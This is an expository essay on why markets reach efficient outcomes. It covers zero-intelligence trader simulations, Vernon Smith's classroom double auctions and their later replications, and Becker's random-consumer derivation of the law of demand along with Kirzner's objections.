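# Zero-intelligence traders: when market rules, not rational agents, produce rational outcomes

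## What a market outcome is and what could explain it

A zero-intelligence trader is a computer program that names prices at random in a market. The economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder introduced such programs in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993). They used a double auction, in which buyers can call out bids and sellers can call out asks at any time, and a trade occurs when a bid and an ask meet. Random traders that merely avoided losses realised nearly all the gains that perfectly rational traders would have. Textbooks usually explain good market outcomes by assuming that buyers and sellers each seek the best deal they can get. If random traders do almost as well, part of the explanation must lie in the market's rules or in the traders' wants and costs.

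The puzzle of why markets work predates zero-intelligence programs. Vernon Smith shared the 2002 Nobel prize in economics for work on laboratory markets. Smith's prize lecture, *Constructivist and Ecological Rationality in Economics* (2002), says that three or four buyers and as many sellers are enough for these markets to work in a wide range of settings. Traders need to know only their own situation, and they don't have to decide systematically or understand economics. Smith considered this a giant victory for the theory of markets, but also proof that the theory is incomplete, because "we do not understand why markets work as they do."

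### A market of six traders

Suppose three buyers each want one unit of a good. Their values, meaning the most each would pay, are 10, 8 and 4 dollars. Three sellers can each supply one unit. Their costs, which they bear only if they sell, are 2, 5 and 9 dollars.

When a buyer with value *v* buys from a seller with cost *c* at price *p*, the buyer gains *v* − *p* and the seller gains *p* − *c*. Together they gain *v* − *c*, because the price cancels. Surplus is the total of *v* − *c* over all trades. The prices of those trades determine how buyers and sellers divide the surplus but don't change its size.

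At any price between 5 and 8, such as 6.50, two buyers want the good (values 10 and 8) and two sellers are willing to sell it (costs 2 and 5). Just below 5, the seller with cost 5 withdraws, leaving more buyers than sellers. Just above 8, the buyer with value 8 withdraws, leaving more sellers than buyers. Two trades at a price between 5 and 8 are therefore the competitive equilibrium, the price and quantity at which the amount buyers want equals the amount sellers offer. The surplus is (10 + 8) − (2 + 5) = 11, and no other set of trades yields more. Economists call the four people who trade at the equilibrium intramarginal, and the buyer with value 4 and the seller with cost 9 extramarginal.

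Now pair the same people differently.

| Buyer's value | Seller's cost | A price that suits both | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.50 | 1 |
| 8 | 5 | 6.50 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.00 | 2 |

All six people trade and come out ahead, yet the surplus is only 6 dollars. Allocative efficiency, the surplus realised as a share of the largest surplus possible, is 6/11, or 55 per cent. Someone who judged the market by the number of trades or satisfied customers would rank this outcome above the equilibrium. But it wastes surplus, because one seller spends 9 dollars producing a unit, while a unit that cost 2 dollars goes to a person who values it at 4.

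A market can also waste surplus when one buyer displaces another. Suppose the buyer with value 4 buys from the seller with cost 2, and the buyer with value 10 buys from the seller with cost 5. The buyer with value 8 is left with only the seller with cost 9, and they cannot agree on a price. Total surplus is 7. In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder gives the loss from such a displacement as the displaced buyer's value minus the value of the buyer who took their place, here 8 − 4 = 4.

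Resale would restore the lost surplus. If the buyer with value 4 sold the unit to the buyer with value 8 for 6 dollars, both would gain and the surplus would return to 11. Leonid Hurwicz, Roy Radner and Stanley Reiter proved a general theorem behind this in 1975. As Gjerstad and Shachat summarise it in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, people who repeatedly propose random trades, but never ones that would hurt them, will under weak conditions reach a Pareto optimal allocation, meaning that nobody can gain any more without somebody losing. So avoiding losses can be enough if trading may continue indefinitely. But experimental markets usually forbid resale, as Sunder points out, and outside the laboratory a buyer may already have consumed the good.

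Smith saw the difficulty in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (1962), a report on a series of classroom markets. On Smith's reading, a demand curve gives the quantity that purchases "cannot exceed" at each price, and how much people actually buy depends on how the market works. In one experiment, the buyers' values and the sellers' costs covered the same range. The buyer with a value of $3.25 could have bought from the seller with a cost of $3.25, the $3.00 buyer from the $3.00 seller, and so on. Everyone would have traded without breaking any restriction, and the surplus would have been zero. The equilibrium is thus a prediction about what people will do, and it can fail even when the supply and demand curves are known exactly.

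### Environment, institution and behaviour

In a 1982 paper on microeconomic systems, Smith divided the possible causes of a market outcome into environment, institution and behaviour, and he repeated the definitions in his Nobel lecture. The environment is the collection of values that define the gains from trade and, more broadly, all the conditions the agents face, such as costs, goods and information. In the small market it is mainly the six numbers. The institution is the language in which traders may send messages, together with the rules on how they exchange messages and when a contract binds. One institution lets anybody shout a price to the whole room, another has pairs haggle in private, and a third lets only sellers name prices. Behaviour is the traders' choice of messages, given the environment and the institution, such as when the seller with cost 2 asks for 7.

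A market outcome depends on the traders' behavior, the market rules, and the values and costs. Traders send messages based on their values and the rules, the rules turn those messages into trades, and the values and costs determine what the trades are worth. Neither the rules nor the traders alone, therefore, determine efficiency.

The scheme also shows why so much of the evidence comes from laboratories. Nobody can calculate the efficiency of a real wheat market without knowing what each buyer would have paid, but in an experiment the researcher sets those values. Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, explained how. The experimenter promises to redeem each unit for a stated sum, so a buyer who pays 6 dollars for a unit redeemable for 10 keeps 4. Anyone who prefers more money to less therefore has a reason to treat the stated sum as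 the unit's value. Smith admitted that this control is imperfect, because people may also find bidding tiresome, enjoy it as a game or care what the others earn, and the experimenter does not observe any of that directly.

### How rational a trader has to be

"Rational" covers several quite different demands on a trader.

The weakest requirement is to avoid losses, which means never buying above value or selling below cost. Economists call this individual rationality, though "no-loss rule" is a plainer name. The seller with cost 2 satisfies it by asking 2.10 or 200. Following the rule takes no memory, no knowledge of other people, and no preference for a large gain over a small one.

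A more sophisticated trader learns from prices. In a model that Gjerstad developed with John Dickhaut, and that Gjerstad and Shachat describe, a seller uses the record of bids, asks and trades to estimate how likely a buyer is to accept each possible ask, then picks the ask with the highest expected gain. Suppose buyers have accepted asks of 6 nine times in ten and asks of 8 half the time. The seller with cost 2 then asks 6, because the expected gain is 0.9 × (6 − 2) = 3.60, compared with 0.5 × (8 − 2) = 3.00 for asking 8.

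This seller already maximises something, but uses a rough picture of the market to do so. Full maximisation means choosing the best strategy given that everyone else is doing the same, taking into account what their bids reveal and how long they will wait. Sunder observes that for most double auctions it is hard even to prove that an equilibrium of such strategies exists, let alone to compute one.

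Economists disagree about where the no-loss rule belongs in Smith's scheme. Sunder considers it so weak that it is hard to tell from the budget or settlement constraints markets already impose. Gjerstad and Shachat object that a market organiser has good reason to stop buyers from bidding more money than they have, but does not know what the good is worth to a buyer and has no reason to care. They seem to be right about ordinary markets. A buyer who values the good at $4 and has $10 can pay $9 for it without breaking any exchange's rules. The distinction is less clear in a laboratory, because the experimenter knows the values and can forbid such a purchase, as Smith did in the 1962 instructions. Outside the laboratory, the no-loss rule describes the trader's own conduct, so a market that works well with loss-avoiding traders does so partly because of how they behave.

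### Swapping the agents and changing the rules

A researcher can find out what each part contributes by replacing the agents while holding the environment and the rules fixed, or by changing the rules while holding the agents fixed. With only six traders, we can do both on paper.

A crude institution pairs buyers with sellers at random. A pair trades if both are willing, and those who have not traded are paired again at random until no willing pair is left. A variant also forbids prices below 4.50 or above 8.50. Both limits lie outside the equilibrium range of 5 to 8, so in standard theory they should make no difference.

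| Rules | Traders | Average surplus | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | Accept any trade | 6 | 55% |
| Random pairs | Refuse losses | 8.83 | 80% |
| Random pairs | Refuse losses and any price worse than 6.50 | 11 | 100% |
| Random pairs with price limits | Accept any trade | 6 | 55% |
| Random pairs with price limits | Refuse losses | 11 | 100% |

Traders who accept anything always produce a surplus of 6, because all six trade and the total is 22 − 16 whatever the draw. Traders who refuse losses reach a surplus of 11 after three of the six possible first draws, 7 after two, and 6 after one (the bad pairing above). Traders who have learned from earlier days that the going price is about 6.50, and who hold out for it, reach 11 every time, because the two extramarginal traders cannot trade at that price.

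The price limits have the same effect in a different way. With a ceiling of 8.50, the seller with cost 9 cannot sell without a loss, and with a floor of 4.50, the buyer with value 4 cannot buy without one. But whoever set the limits had to know roughly where the equilibrium lay, so some of the knowledge has moved from the traders to the designer. The limits also raise efficiency by 20 percentage points only if the traders refuse to trade at a loss. If the traders accept anything, efficiency stays at 55 per cent, so the credit cannot be divided between rules and behaviour by simple addition.

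Changing the rules is the older of the two methods. Healy notes in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of course slides, that Smith's 1982 paper already separated experiments that vary the environment from those that vary the institution. Two years earlier, Smith had written that he knew no way to understand why institutions are as they are except to try out alternatives. The drawback with human subjects is that they notice a new rule and adjust to it, so their behaviour changes along with the institution. A program that bids at random does not adjust, so any difference in the outcome comes from the rule.

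In standard theory, price floors below the equilibrium and ceilings above it should have no effect, but in laboratory experiments with people they do. In *Double Auction Dynamics* (Gode and Sunder, 2003), a simple model with random traders accounted for many of these discrepancies, but not all.

### What a mindless agent can show

A random trader substituted for a real one is a null model, an agent designed to show what happens without a particular ability. If the outcome still appears, the ability was not necessary for it, at least under those rules and in that environment. In the small market with price limits, for example, traders realise the full surplus without knowing the going price, so that knowledge is not necessary for full efficiency there.

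This does not contradict the usual economic theorems, which typically show that maximising behaviour is sufficient for an efficient outcome, not that it is necessary. In a passage about whether markets require selfishness, Smith complained that economists confuse the two. Sunder also says that the purpose of assuming simple agents was to make the analysis tractable, "not to challenge or criticize maximization assumptions."

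A null model also does not show what real traders do. If the people who hold out for 6.50 trade in the market with price limits, the surplus is again 11. They use their knowledge in every trade, but efficiency would be the same if they had none. An observer could tell the two groups apart by their prices, because the knowledgeable traders all deal at 6.50, while the others may trade anywhere from 4.50 to 8.50. A null model that matches real traders on efficiency may therefore match them poorly on price convergence, which means that trade prices move towards the equilibrium price and stay there.

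The abilities left to the mindless agent also matter. Traders who refuse losses know their own values and act on them, and the table shows what happens when they stop doing so. When a null model falls short, something is missing, but we can't tell from the failure alone what it is. For example, loss-avoiding traders in random pairs reach 80 per cent, and either a learned price or a pair of price limits would supply the rest.

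Such a result may not hold in other markets. In *Markets as Artifacts* (2002), Sunder wrote that allocative efficiency is largely independent of variations in individual behaviour "under classical conditions". A random trader that does well under those conditions may do badly where goods last for many periods or where traders must guess what an asset is worth.

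## Vernon Smith's double auctions with human traders

The first published market experiment seemed to be evidence against competitive equilibrium. In 1948 the Harvard economist Edward Chamberlin gave each student a card with a value or a cost and let buyers and sellers walk around the room, haggling in pairs. When a pair agreed, their price was posted on the blackboard. The market ran for only one trading period. According to Plott's *Industrial Organization Theory and Experimental Economics*, Chamberlin described such markets as "purely" but not "perfectly" competitive, and thought the principles of monopolistic competition would explain them better than supply and demand.

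The results seemed to support Chamberlin. A summary by the economist Alvin Roth, quoted in the blog post *chamberlin vs smith in roth 1995* (2016), covers 46 markets. In 42 of them the students made more trades than the equilibrium predicts, and in the other four they made exactly as many. The average price was below the equilibrium price in 39 of the 46. The extra trades are the kind of waste that bad pairing produced in the market of six traders. But according to Berczi (1979), in *Chamberlin's Experimental Markets Revisited*, Chamberlin found the low prices surprising and unexplainable.

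Vernon Smith had been a subject in Chamberlin's experiment, and in 1955 he began running his own markets. He made two main changes. Traders called out their bids and asks to the whole room instead of bargaining in private, and when a trading period ended, the market opened again with the same cards. In his 1962 report, Smith especially emphasized the repetition, because it let traders correct their mistakes. He could imagine a real market approaching equilibrium "only through some learning mechanism of this kind". But since he made both changes at once, we can't determine which one mattered by comparing his results with Chamberlin's.

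### Test 1

Smith's first test had 11 buyers and 11 sellers. The buyers' values and the sellers' costs both ran from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. Each trader knew only the value or cost on their own card and could trade one unit per period. At a price of $2.00, six buyers had values high enough to buy and six sellers had costs low enough to sell, so the equilibrium was six trades at $2.00.

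A period lasted five to ten minutes. Anyone could raise a hand and shout an offer, such as "Buy at $1.00", and anyone on the other side could accept it. An accepted offer was a binding contract, and the two traders dropped out until the next period. When offers no longer led to contracts, Smith called for final bids, closed the market and reopened it for the next "day", with every buyer wanting a new unit and every seller holding one. He paid the students nothing, but asked them to think of the gap between their price and the number on their card as profit.

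| Period | Average price | Trades | Coefficient of convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.80 | 5 | 11.8 |
| 2 | $1.86 | 5 | 8.1 |
| 3 | $2.02 | 5 | 5.2 |
| 4 | $2.03 | 7 | 5.5 |
| 5 | $2.03 | 6 | 3.5 |

The last column is Smith's measure of price convergence. If *P*₀ is the equilibrium price and *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ are the prices of the *n* trades in a period, then

α = 100 × σ₀ / *P*₀, where σ₀ = √[((*p*₁ − *P*₀)² + … + (*p*ₙ − *P*₀)²) / *n*].

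σ₀ is the standard deviation of prices around the equilibrium price, here $2.00, rather than around their average. If every trade were at $1.80, prices would have no scatter, but α would still be 10. In period 1 of the test, an α of 11.8 means that prices were typically about 24 cents from equilibrium. Most of that distance came from prices being low overall, since they averaged 20 cents below equilibrium. By period 5 the typical distance was 7 cents.

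In four of the five periods, no extramarginal buyer or seller made a contract, and in period 4 only one of each did. If these were the two closest to the margin, a buyer with a value of $1.75 and a seller with a cost of $2.25, surplus fell from the maximum of $7.50 to $7.00, an efficiency of 93 per cent. The average price that period was only 3 cents from equilibrium.

### When prices stayed away from equilibrium

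Prices moved strongly towards the prediction in eight of the ten tests, but not in test 4. Every seller's card in that test showed a cost of $3.10, so supply was flat and the predicted price was $3.10, at which no seller would earn anything. Average prices fell from $3.53 in the first period to $3.32 in the third and then stopped falling. Smith tried to get them falling again by giving the buyers new cards with lower values, but prices stayed between $3.25 and $3.30. In the other markets, a few sellers with low costs would accept a low price, and the rest then gave in. The sellers in test 4 all had the same cost, and they all held out for higher prices.

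Smith later repeated the design with real money, adding 5 cents for each trade. The market settled in the second period, and in the third all trades took place at $3.10. It seems that the original sellers saw no point in a sale that earned them no profit, and that an extra 5 cents was enough to make such a sale worthwhile.

Under other schedules, prices still approached the predicted equilibrium, but more slowly. In Test 7 the sellers had much more to gain at equilibrium than the buyers, and several sold at low prices at first because they still made a good profit. The average price started at $2.12 and took six periods to reach $3.34, still 6 cents short of the prediction. Test 6 had a fixed supply from sellers whose costs were all far below the predicted price of $10.75. Prices averaged $5.29 in the first period and $10.90 in the fourth.

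In Test 8 Smith changed the rules and let only the sellers name prices, roughly as in a shop. Early in the first period this favoured sellers, and five buyers paid between $2.69 and $2.80, above the equilibrium price of $2.25. Then the remaining sellers undercut each other, and later buyers paid as little as $2.00. The early buyers saw this and refused high offers from then on. For the next three periods prices averaged $2.12 to $2.20, and α rose from 2.9 to about 7. Smith suggested that buyers who cannot bid reveal very little about how eager they are to buy.

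When Smith let buyers quote again, the average price immediately came close to equilibrium. But prices did not become less scattered, with α at 7.8 and then 6.1. The experiment used one group of students with no comparison group, and the bad bargains of the first period may have affected later trading as much as the rule did. Smith asked for more experiments before anyone drew a firm conclusion.

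### What pushes the price

The standard account of how prices adjust comes from the nineteenth-century French economist Léon Walras. In his account, the price falls when sellers offer more units at the current price than buyers want, and a larger excess makes it fall faster. Smith proposed that traders respond to money instead of quantities. A seller who sees a trade at a high price compares that price with their own cost and sees the difference as profit they could make. More sellers expect such a profit than can make one, so they cut their asks to get at least some of it.

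Smith expressed this with a quantity he called virtual rent, the total gain if everyone willing to trade at a price *p* could do so. With *D* for the quantity demanded and *S* for the quantity supplied at each price, it is

*R*(*p*) = ∫ₚ^∞ *D*(*x*) d*x* + ∫₀^*p* *S*(*x*) d*x*.

The slope of *R* is the excess supply, *S*(*p*) − *D*(*p*). It is zero at equilibrium, where *R* is smallest. Under Walras's hypothesis, the speed of the price change therefore depends on the slope of *R*, while under Smith's "excess-rent" hypothesis it depends on how far *R* is above its minimum.

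For most schedules, excess supply and excess rent rise and fall together, but they do not in a market with two buyers who value the good at 18 dollars and four sellers with a cost of 10. Excess supply is two units at any price between 10 and 18. At a price of 12, the virtual rent is 2 × 6 + 4 × 2 = 20, compared with 16 at the equilibrium price of 10, so the excess rent is 4. At a price of 16, the excess rent is 12. Under Walras's hypothesis, the price should fall equally fast from 12 and 16, but under Smith's it should fall faster from 16.

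In 1962 Smith compared the hypotheses by regressing each change in price on excess demand and then on excess rent. A good equation should predict no price change at equilibrium, and the excess-rent equations came closer to this. He called the evidence "sharply in favor" of his own excess-rent hypothesis. But nearly all his supply and demand schedules sloped. Al-Ubaydli, List and Price point out in *The Nature of Excess* (2010) that when either schedule slopes strictly, each level of excess supply corresponds to exactly one level of excess rent. Data from such a market can separate the hypotheses only if one assumes a particular shape, such as a straight line, for the relationship between price changes and excess demand or excess rent.

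Smith had seen the problem, and in 1965 he ran markets with constant excess supply, like the one above. Al-Ubaydli, List and Price reconstructed the data from his charts and found the result fragile. Smith had pooled markets with an excess of two, five and eight units. When they analysed each size of excess separately, with and without the prices near equilibrium, excess rent had a significant effect in only one of six regressions.

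So they ran a new test, with two active buyers and four active sellers. Before trading began, the experimenter announced the price of a trade in "a similar market", chosen at random to be either a quarter or three quarters of the way from the sellers' cost to the buyers' value. They ran 14 sessions with double auctions and 20 with haggling in pairs. If Walras was right, the first trade should have fallen below the announced price by the same amount whichever price was announced. Instead, the drop grew by 64 to 87 cents for each extra dollar in the announced price, in both kinds of market.

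This is good evidence against the Walrasian prediction but somewhat weaker evidence for Smith's. If traders had ignored the announced price, each extra dollar in it would have made the drop to the first trade a full dollar larger. They did take some account of it, since a higher announcement went with a higher first price in all four versions of the experiment, though in one version the difference could easily have been chance. Sellers who merely discounted a rumour would produce a similar pattern. The change from the first trade to the second is more convincing, because the traders had set the earlier price themselves, and the price again fell more from a higher starting point. Neither hypothesis includes a detailed model of how an individual trader decides what to bid.

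### Larger samples and harder markets

Teachers have since repeated Smith's experiment on a large scale. From 2013 to 2017, students on the online teaching platform MobLab took part in about 9,000 trading periods, in classes from Canada to Singapore. In the most common design, five buyers and five sellers could each trade up to three units. Prices in a period started on average 15 per cent above equilibrium and ended within 2 per cent of it. Efficiency averaged 81.5 per cent, which is lower than laboratories usually report. But most classes played only one or two periods, few students were trading for money, and the software warned them about losing trades but did not prevent them. Just under half of the missing surplus was lost because extramarginal traders traded, and the rest because nobody made some of the profitable trades available.

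In the same data, prices and efficiency were only loosely connected. The correlation between efficiency and the distance of prices from equilibrium was −0.07 in the first three periods and −0.41 from the fourth period on. Inexperienced traders can evidently realise much of the surplus even when prices are rather erratic.

Ikica, Jantschgi and colleagues (2023), in *Competitive Market Behavior*, ran 104 double auctions with more than 1,700 subjects under controlled conditions. Traders knew only their own values or costs, and prices converged after a few periods. Early prices were typically below equilibrium, which favored buyers, as in Smith's Test 1 but unlike in the pooled classroom data. The price that markets converge to therefore seems much more regular than the path prices take to reach it.

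The economist John List took the experiment to conventions where dealers and collectors trade sports cards. *Testing the Hayek hypothesis* (Al-Ubaydli, Boettke and Albrecht, 2022) collects the results. Twelve dealers acted as sellers and 12 visitors as buyers, and List gave the sellers costs and the buyers values for an imaginary good. They haggled as they usually would there, so the market was much closer to Chamberlin's than to Smith's, except that it ran for five periods.

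With symmetric schedules, the equilibrium was seven trades at a price between $13 and $14. The adults averaged 7.3 trades at $13.50 in the first period, with an efficiency of 89 per cent. Private haggling therefore does not always produce Chamberlin's excess of trades, even before traders can learn from earlier periods of the same market, although these adults had on average traded for years. When List gave all the sellers the same cost of $13.50, as Smith had done in Test 4, prices began near $16, with about half the efficient number of trades. By the fifth period, prices had fallen to $13.70.

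Children under 13 did much worse at first. In markets of 24 children, efficiency over five periods was 43, 40, 71, 84 and 95 per cent. Twelve children with little trading experience were still at 71 per cent in the fifth period, though List ran only two such sessions. Together with the adults' results, this suggests that repetition did more than public quotation to make Smith's markets differ from Chamberlin's, and that experience gained elsewhere can partly replace repetition.

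Publicity may even reduce efficiency when sellers collude. Smith concluded that small markets tend towards equilibrium if all bids, offers and trades are public and nobody colludes. In a later field experiment, List and a co-author let four sellers, each with three units, meet privately before trading. Efficiency averaged 86 per cent when the experimenters announced every price exactly and 91 per cent when they added random noise to the announcements, possibly because sellers could no longer tell who was breaking their agreement. The difference is only marginally significant and rests on three sessions of each kind.

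Smith's traders had the advantage of facing the same supply and demand for several periods in a row, which real markets seldom offer. Sherstyuk, Phankitnirundorn and Roberts (2020), in *Randomized Double Auctions*, removed that advantage. They gave all 8 to 12 traders the same declining values, $275 for a first unit, $225 for a second and so on, but a new random stock of the good each period, like a harvest. Part of the draw was common to everyone and part was individual. Traders with a poor harvest had reason to buy and those with a good one had reason to sell, so roles changed along with the equilibrium price.

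Average efficiency began at 65 to 85 per cent and rose as the traders gained experience. In almost 90 per cent of cases, people bought or sold in the direction the equilibrium predicts. In periods when there was little to gain from trading, they still bought and resold a good deal (resale matters more for assets that last), and sometimes left the group with less surplus than if nobody had traded. Efficiency was higher when the experimenters assigned people more stable roles as buyers or sellers.

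Kimbrough and Smyth (2018), in *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction*, looked for conditions under which the double auction would fail. They used four buyers and four sellers, with flat schedules that give the entire surplus to one side at the equilibrium price. Smith and Arlington Williams had already shown that prices converge in such markets when traders know only their own values and costs. All six of their sessions reached equilibrium within five periods. But in four earlier markets where Smith told everyone the full schedules, convergence was unreliable. Sellers who knew how much the buyers stood to gain held out for more, and buyers gave way.

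Kimbrough and Smyth gave their traders full information and found that prices still converged fairly well. When a single trader had market power, meaning they could profit by withholding units, prices and quantities departed from equilibrium whether or not traders knew the schedules. Full information seemed to change only how traders divided the surplus.

### What the traders had to contribute

Smith believed that learning was necessary, and part of the evidence supports him. In Test 1, prices moved closer to the $2.00 equilibrium over successive periods, even though the cards and rules stayed the same. Traders without memory would start each period afresh, so apart from luck, their prices should be no closer to equilibrium in the fifth period than in the first. Steady improvement requires traders to carry something over from earlier periods.

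How much traders must learn is less clear. In Tests 9 and 10 Smith reused the cards from Test 7 but let everyone trade two units per period, which gave them twice the practice. Test 10 got as close to equilibrium in three periods as Test 7 had in six. Test 9 did not, despite having the same cards and rules as Test 10. Its average price after three periods was $3.07, further from the predicted $3.40 than Test 7's average of $3.23 at the same stage. Differences between groups of students were evidently large enough to hide the effect of practice or be mistaken for it.

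The subjects' abilities varied between tests, but so did other conditions. Test 5 used a graduate class in economic theory, whose α soon fell below 1 per cent, lower than in any other test. However, the test also had its own supply and demand schedules, and after Smith raised demand, the same students overshot the new equilibrium price and two extramarginal sellers traded. Al-Ubaydli, Boettke and Albrecht report double auctions in African villages, where people with little experience of markets realised less of the surplus and prices did not converge. When List varied the experience of adult traders, efficiency was highest with experienced buyers and inexperienced sellers, and lowest when both sides were experienced, though he ran only one session of each kind.

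Everyone in these markets, even the youngest child, could remember a price and prefer a larger gain to a smaller one. Smith and his successors changed the rules, the schedules and what people knew, but they could not remove those abilities. This matters most for efficiency, because the extramarginal traders in Test 1 stayed out from the first period, when there was no earlier period to learn from. The students may have achieved this by bargaining well, or the auction may have excluded those traders without much help from the students' bargaining. Testing which explanation is right requires traders who cannot bargain well, such as the random programs that Gode and Sunder later used in place of the students.

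## Becker's random consumers and the downward slope of demand

In February 1962, two months before Smith's classroom report appeared in the same journal, the economist Gary Becker published *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory*, which analyzed hypothetical consumers without the abilities that Smith could not remove from his students. Becker used them to derive the law of demand, which holds that people buy less of a good when its price rises. Textbooks derive this law by assuming that consumers spend their money in the way they like best, but Becker's consumers had no preferences to act on.

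### Choosing without preferences

Suppose a consumer spends all of an income *M* on two goods, one priced at *p* per unit and the other at 1. If the consumer buys *x* units of the first and *y* of the second, then *px* + *y* = *M*. On a graph, the bundles that satisfy this equation form the budget line, along which *x* runs from 0 to *M*/*p*.

Becker's "impulsive" consumer picks a point on this line at random, with every point equally likely. Nobody can predict what one such consumer will buy, but the average over many of them is the midpoint of the line, where *x* = *M*/(2*p*). This quantity falls as *p* rises.

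| Price | Income | Most one consumer can buy | Average purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| 4 | 100 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 150 | 37.5 | 18.75 |

The last row adjusts for the fact that a price rise also makes consumers poorer, which might by itself lead them to buy less. To isolate the effect of relative prices, economists imagine raising income until consumers can just afford the old bundle again. The old average bundle of 25 units of the first good and 50 of the second costs 4 × 25 + 50 = 150 at the new price. With income raised to that level, average purchases of the first good still fall by a quarter.

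Individual impulsive consumers often buy more when the price rises. One in four does so when it goes from 2 to 4 and income stays at 100. Peck (2004), in *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and Irrational Behavior*, simulated 43 of these consumers on a spreadsheet. They bought 42.6 units on average at a price of 1, 22.7 at a price of 2 and 14.5 at a price of 4. But of the 14 whose purchases Peck lists, eight bought more at a higher price at least once. The law of demand is therefore reliable only for the average of many such consumers, and smaller price changes require more of them. If the price rises only from 2 to 2.20, the average purchase of 50 impulsive consumers still has about a one in five chance of going up. With 1,000 consumers, the chance is negligible.

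Becker's other type, the "inert" consumer, keeps buying the same bundle as long as they can afford it. Suppose such consumers start out spread evenly along the first budget line, and the price of the good doubles to 4 while income rises to 150. Those who bought up to 25 units can still afford their old bundle and keep it. If the rest cut back only on the good whose price rose, and only as far as they must, average purchases across all consumers fall from 25 to 21.9. Some assumption of this kind is necessary for the average to fall, because if the consumers who had to change had instead spent all their money on that good, the average would have stayed at 25. Inert consumers also ignore a price cut that leaves them with money to spare. Langlois (1985) points out in *Rationality, institutions, and explanation* that anyone who prefers more to less would notice the unspent income and use it.

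Becker extended the argument to firms, replacing the consumer's budget constraint with the firm's need to break even. Suppose it costs a firm 16 + *q*² dollars to produce *q* units. At a price of 10 dollars, the firm avoids a loss by producing anything from 2 to 8 units, and at a price of 17 anything from 1 to 16. Firms that pick an output at random from these ranges produce 5 units on average at the lower price and 8.5 at the higher, so supply slopes upward. With this cost function, a firm that maximises profit would also produce 5 and 8.5 units, but at a price of 10 it would earn 9 dollars, while the random firms would earn 6 on average.

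Firms are less tightly constrained than shoppers. Shoppers can't buy what they can't pay for, but a firm can keep losing money until its funds or credit run out. For this reason, the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who calls Becker's article brilliant in *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018), finds its argument about firms less tidy. Over longer periods, though, competition may discipline firms more than households. In the model of *irrationality proofness* (2013), production is fully efficient as long as the rational firms can together make everything the irrational ones can, while households may keep making mistakes indefinitely.

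### The maximiser who does not exist

The average *M*/(2*p*) is also what a consumer would buy if they maximised the product *xy*, a special case of the Cobb-Douglas utility function, and therefore always spent half their income on each good. Someone who saw only the market totals could fit this consumer to them perfectly and conclude that people value the two goods in that way, even though nobody in the market has those tastes or maximises anything.

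The error would matter for any judgement about welfare. Suppose the impulsive consumers did have those tastes but still chose at random. The demand curve would be the same, but at a price of 2 and an income of 100 dollars, they would waste about a fifth of their income. The bundles they ended up with would on average be worth no more to them than bundles they could have chosen for about 79 dollars.

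Becker wrote that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational". Sundstrom (2014) warns against reading too much into this claim. A downward slope is a much weaker property than efficiency. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer (2013), in *The economic consequences of homo economicus*, conclude that anyone who accepts Becker's argument can still believe that markets are orderly but must stop believing that they are optimal. That goes a little too far, since the argument shows only that orderly demand isn't evidence of optimality. Shalizi concludes that the assumption of rationality should be dropped if it makes no difference to the predictions, whereas Becker thought he was defending the assumption by showing that its predictions hold even when it is false.

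### Who changes the price?

Becker's consumers respond to a price that somebody else has set. Israel Kirzner, an economist of the Austrian school, which studies markets as processes of discovery, made this the central point of a reply in August 1962. Langlois quotes him as writing that "it cannot be assumed that all market participants are price-takers". If consumers can act without reasoning, it is because the sellers who set prices reason for them.

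In a small example, ten impulsive consumers with 100 dollars each want 500/*p* units in total at price *p*, and a shop has 125 units. They want all 125 at a price of 4 dollars but 250 at a price of 2, so at the lower price many go home with less than they wanted. Purposeful buyers would then offer more, and a purposeful seller would charge more. The demand curve gives the price at which the market would clear, but Becker's consumers don't raise their offers, and nothing else in the model moves the price there. According to Kirzner, prices move because people whose plans have failed make better ones. He also thought it odd to discard what economists know about human purposes. If molecules acted purposefully, he wrote in a passage that Liberty Matters' *Austrian versus Chicago Formalism* (2018) quotes, no physicist would dare to ignore the fact.

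Becker answered in February 1963. He argued that when the price is so high that some firms cannot sell all they want, the set of prices and outputs open to firms shrinks, and the average price they ask falls whether or not they are rational. Kirzner replied, in a rejoinder printed alongside, that in the short run nothing stops firms from asking any price they like. An irrational firm with unsold goods, he argued, could raise its price instead of lowering it.

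Langlois sides with Kirzner on the short run. In the longer run, firms that charge too much may go bankrupt, which would bring the average price down without anybody deciding to lower it. But if firms set their prices at random each period, those that charge too much today are not especially likely to fail first. Selection works only if firms keep their pricing habits long enough to be harmed by them. Bankruptcy also involves creditors who notice the firm's trouble and act on it, so creditors do some of the reasoning instead of firms.

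Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer think Kirzner's objection "dissolves" because market rules can move prices without anyone purposefully setting them, as when Gode and Sunder combined random choice with Smith's auction. This answers the objection for markets with such rules, but not for a shop, where prices change only when the shopkeeper changes them.

### What the randomness and the budget must be like

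Equal probabilities are convenient but unnecessary. In *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, Peck (2006) lets the share of income that a consumer spends on the good follow any probability distribution. If the average share is *a*, the average purchase is *aM*/*p*, which falls as the price rises whether *a* is 10 per cent, half or any other share above zero.

The distribution must not change with the price, however. Suppose shoppers take a high price as a sign of quality, and the average share of income they spend on the good rises from 30 per cent at a price of 2 to 80 per cent at a price of 4. With an income of 100, average purchases rise from 15 to 20, though every shopper still chooses at random and stays within budget. Becker's downward slope therefore depends on both the budget and his assumption that prices affect people only through what they can afford.

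Economists apply the law of demand beyond shopping. For instance, they expect less crime when punishments get harsher, and Becker later became famous for such applications. His 1962 argument does not support these applications. Marcus Shera, writing for Econlib in 2023, illustrates this with a pedestrian who meets a mugger and can either hand over money or keep walking. A pedestrian who understands the danger hands over the money. One who chooses at random keeps walking exactly as often as if the mugger were not there, because the threat makes an option worse without removing it. A higher price in a shop puts some bundles out of reach even for people who haven't looked at the price, whereas a threat or a fine only affects people who take it into account.

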